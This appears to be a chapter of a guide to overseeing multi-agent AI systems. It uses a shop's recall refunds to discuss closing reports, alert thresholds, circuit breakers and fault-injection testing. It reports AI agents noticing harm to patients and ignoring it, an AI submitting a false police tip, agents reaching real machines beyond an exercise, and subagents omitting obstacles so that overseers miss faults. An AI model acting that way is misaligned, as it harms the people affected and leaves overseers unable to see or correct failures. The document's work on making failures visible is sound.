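Agents in a team may not look for problems at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders on the same programming tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

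With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did, by an average of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A shop therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone or from how the team did on another task.

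To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent. Some agents noticed harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The average safety gap shrank from 24 points to four when the analysis accounted for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it. This fits *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The evidence is only a statistical association, though, and in the news task these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for just one model.

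The most reliable remedy combined a document from the manager stating the safety requirements for the whole system with the appointment of one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, neither did a rule that coders must report any safety concern to the manager, perhaps because the coders weren't looking for safety problems.

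By analogy, the shop should make one agent responsible for checking all 20 orders and let it stop any of them. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured how safe the finished programs were, not what the agents told a person.

### A false tip that took two months to find

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam label kept the harm small but may also have removed the most likely source of a complaint.

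Anthropic had been slow to find earlier incidents too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes a hacking exercise in which Claude models reached real machines because they couldn't distinguish them from the exercise's fictional network. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for such incidents, but only after OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own. By then, Anthropic's earliest incident was about five months old. According to the article, the number of known incidents depends on who audits, and almost no other company publishes how many runs it examined. Similarly, a shop that has recorded no failures needs to know how many orders anyone checked.

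### The closing report for the 20 orders

Every batch should end with a count of its effects, which the runtime takes from its own log and not from the agent's summary. Four categories are enough:

- *Clean* effects are the ones the shop wanted.
- *Offset* effects were wrong, but a rollback or compensating action has dealt with them.
- *Leaked* effects were wrong and still stand, or have done harm that nobody can undo.
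- *Unresolved* effects may or may not have happened.

Calls that never ran have no effects, but the report should list them so that the numbers add up to 60. Atomix keeps a similar record of which held calls went out.

Suppose the shop compares the orders with the recall notice only after the agent has finished. Orders 4 and 17 turn out to contain a different product. The runtime restores both records and charges both cards again, but one bank declines the charge. The refund for order 13 has timed out, so the runtime is still holding that customer's email.

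| | Clean | Offset | Leaked | Unresolved | Never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order records | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emails | 17 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two mistaken emails count as leaked even if the shop has apologised, because the customers have read them. Under the table, the report should tell the overseer what to do, with the most urgent item first:

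> Three of the 20 orders need a person. The customer for **order 13** needs a call today, because they may still be using a recalled product and have had no email. Their $100 refund timed out, and the payment service has not confirmed it. **Order 17** did not contain the recalled product, but the customer has read an email saying that it is dangerous. The record is back in place with shipping on hold, but the bank declined the new $100 charge. This customer needs a call to correct the email and agree on payment. **Order 4** had the same mistake and the same email, but the new charge went through, so this customer needs a call to apologise. Both mistakes probably came from version 1 of the order list, which contains a misread product code. The other 18 orders match the recall notice, but nobody has yet searched for recalled orders missing from the list. The refund for **order 9** failed once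 and succeeded on the second attempt without help.

The sentence about missing orders is there because the counts cover only what the agent did, so an order that the agent wrongly left off the list won't appear in any column.

The shop's statistics should count the three offset effects as failures. Otherwise, an agent that gets one order in ten wrong and repairs every mistake looks the same as one that makes no mistakes, until a repair fails. Compensating actions can even improve the figures, since each one that works counts as another successful call. In this batch, only one of the 60 planned calls ended in an error, but seven of the 59 effects (12%) were not clean.

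### Small failures and too many alerts

Splitting work among subagents can keep each one's failures below the level that triggers an alert. If the shop sets an alert at three failed orders per subagent and each of the four subagents has two, eight of the 20 orders fail without alerting anyone.

The solution is to pool the errors. Suppose that 2% of calls normally fail, and that a fault shared by all four subagents raises this to 10%. The shop runs 50 batches of 60 calls a day, and one batch in 100 has the shared fault. Over 100 days, that makes 50 faulty batches and 4,950 normal ones. If calls fail independently at these rates, three possible rules would give the following results on average:

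| Alert when | Faulty batches found, out of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any call fails | 50 | 3,477 |
| One subagent has three failures | 28 | 60 |
| The whole batch has five failures | 36 | 35 |

Pooling the subagents' error counts finds more of the faults with fewer false alarms. It works less well when a fault affects only one subagent, because the other three dilute the total, so the shop should also keep a separate limit for each subagent. All the parts have to count errors the same way. If one subagent's runtime leaves out successful retries, its faults will be missing from the pool.

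The first rule finds every fault, but it also produces about 35 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than an hour a day. The bigger problem is that the reviewer may stop reading them, just as testers in Anthropic's approval experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already produce more material than people can meaningfully review.

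Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. Their work is a position paper that draws on research into many kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how many alerts an agent's overseer can handle.

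For the shop, a leaked or unresolved effect should interrupt someone immediately, because a customer may be waiting or in danger. Effects that have been offset can go in the closing report. Single retries only need to be counted, with an alarm if the rate rises.

### When to stop starting new batches

The shop can also use these counts to stop the agent before it repeats a mistake. It could start no new batch if more than 5% of the last 60 effects were not clean. After the recall, at 12%, the agent would then have to wait until someone had looked into it. The shop should set the limit in advance, since an employee with a queue of waiting customers will be tempted to raise it. It should also require a minimum number of faulty effects before the agent is stopped, because a single failure in a batch of three calls is 33%.

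An ordinary circuit breaker makes a trial call and, if it succeeds, closes to let calls resume. This works for a payment service that has stopped responding, but not for a misread product code, because calls using the wrong code still succeed and the breaker would close at once. The runtime can restart by itself after a timeout, but a person should have to restart it after a wrong refund or email.

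Stopping also does harm if customers are still using a dangerous product. The shop could halt the refunds while an employee checks the list and sends the safety warnings by hand.

### Testing whether the overseer finds out

The shop can test all of this by causing failures on purpose, which engineers call *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults in communication between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in live use.

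Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. One system writes code, one answers questions about tables, and one shops on a simulated website. The researchers used three methods that left the systems' design unchanged. They altered the agents' prompts, rewrote an agent's output before it reached a tool or another agent, and repeated or misdirected messages. For each fault *f*, they calculated a robustness score:

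*RS*(*f*) = tasks completed despite *f* / tasks completed without any fault.

They also measured how often a system noticed the fault and responded, how often that response fixed the immediate error, and how often the task then succeeded.

The coding system, MetaGPT, scored above 93% when messages were duplicated or went to the wrong agent, because its message software filters such messages automatically. When the fault was an unworkable plan, it scored 56% with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model. The table system, in which one agent checks another's answers and sends mistakes back, scored over 89% on the same fault with both models.

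In another test, Jia and colleagues told the checking agent to trust the other agent's answers unconditionally, then inserted errors into the other agent's reasoning. The table system's score fell to 6% with GPT-5 but only to 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the instruction and questioned the answers. If a shop tells its agents to "report only problems you can't solve", a more obedient model may leave more problems unreported.

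These measures are about recovery. A system that silently repairs every fault gets a perfect robustness score, even if no person ever learns that anything went wrong. The shop therefore needs another measure, which could be called visibility:

*V*(*f*) = injected faults that the overseer learned about / injected faults.

The tests should cover each point at which a call can fail. With test accounts, the shop could try these:

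| Where the fault occurs | What the test does | What the closing report should say |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call acts | The payment service refuses the first request and accepts the second | One clean refund, after one retry |
| During the call | A script that should change five records stops after three, and the runtime restores them | Three effects offset, two never ran |
| After the call acts | The refund goes through, but the reply gets lost | One refund unresolved, until the payment service confirms it |
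| Inside a compensation | The bank declines the new charge | One refund leaked, with the name of the person handling it |
| No error at all | The list includes an order for a safe product | The wrong order, and every effect it caused |

The system can pass the last test only if something compares the orders with the recall notice.

Overseers can find hidden faults by running each test twice, once with the fault and once without it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into agents' messages, model calls and tool calls, and saves matching records of the normal and faulty runs. The tool doesn't yet compare the records, so a person has to. If the closing reports from the two runs are identical, the system has hidden the fault.

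The shop should then ask the overseer what went wrong, because a log entry proves only that the runtime sent an alert, not that anyone read it. Twenty tests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, only that the overseer misses fewer than about 14% of such faults. Repeating the tests every few weeks would improve the estimate and give the overseer some of the practice that a reliable system doesn't provide.

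### What each design leaves visible

No study has compared ways of containing failures by how much an overseer can still see, so the ranking below, from most visible to least, is a judgement. It assumes that the shop keeps only the records each design needs to work, with no separate log or closing reports.

| Design | What the overseer can still see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holding calls until commit | The held call, before it does any harm | Inference from how Atomix and Cordon work |
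| Quarantining affected work | The paused tasks and their links to the error | Evidence that Airlock never wrongly reported an error as contained in a stress test; inference that people would notice |
| Compensating actions | Both the effect and its offset, such as two entries on a card statement | Inference |
| Separate pools and cells | A failure in one part, which the overall average may hide | Evidence from Google's canary releases; inference for agents |
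| Subagents with separate contexts | Whatever the subagent includes in its summary | Evidence from OpenAI's tests of omitted obstacles; inference for subagents |
| Restoring a snapshot | An unfinished task, but no record of why | Inference |
| Retries and fallbacks | An ordinary success | Evidence from Amazon's outage for fallbacks; calculation for retries |

Snapshots rank above retries because a task restored from a snapshot is still unfinished, so someone may ask what happened. A successful retry gives nobody a reason to ask.

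A log outside the agent's reach would remove much of the difference between these designs, and would help retries and snapshots the most. The ranking matters more when the shop uses a supplier's agent and can't change what the agent records. In that case, the shop should put its own software between the agent and the payment service to hold and count the refunds.
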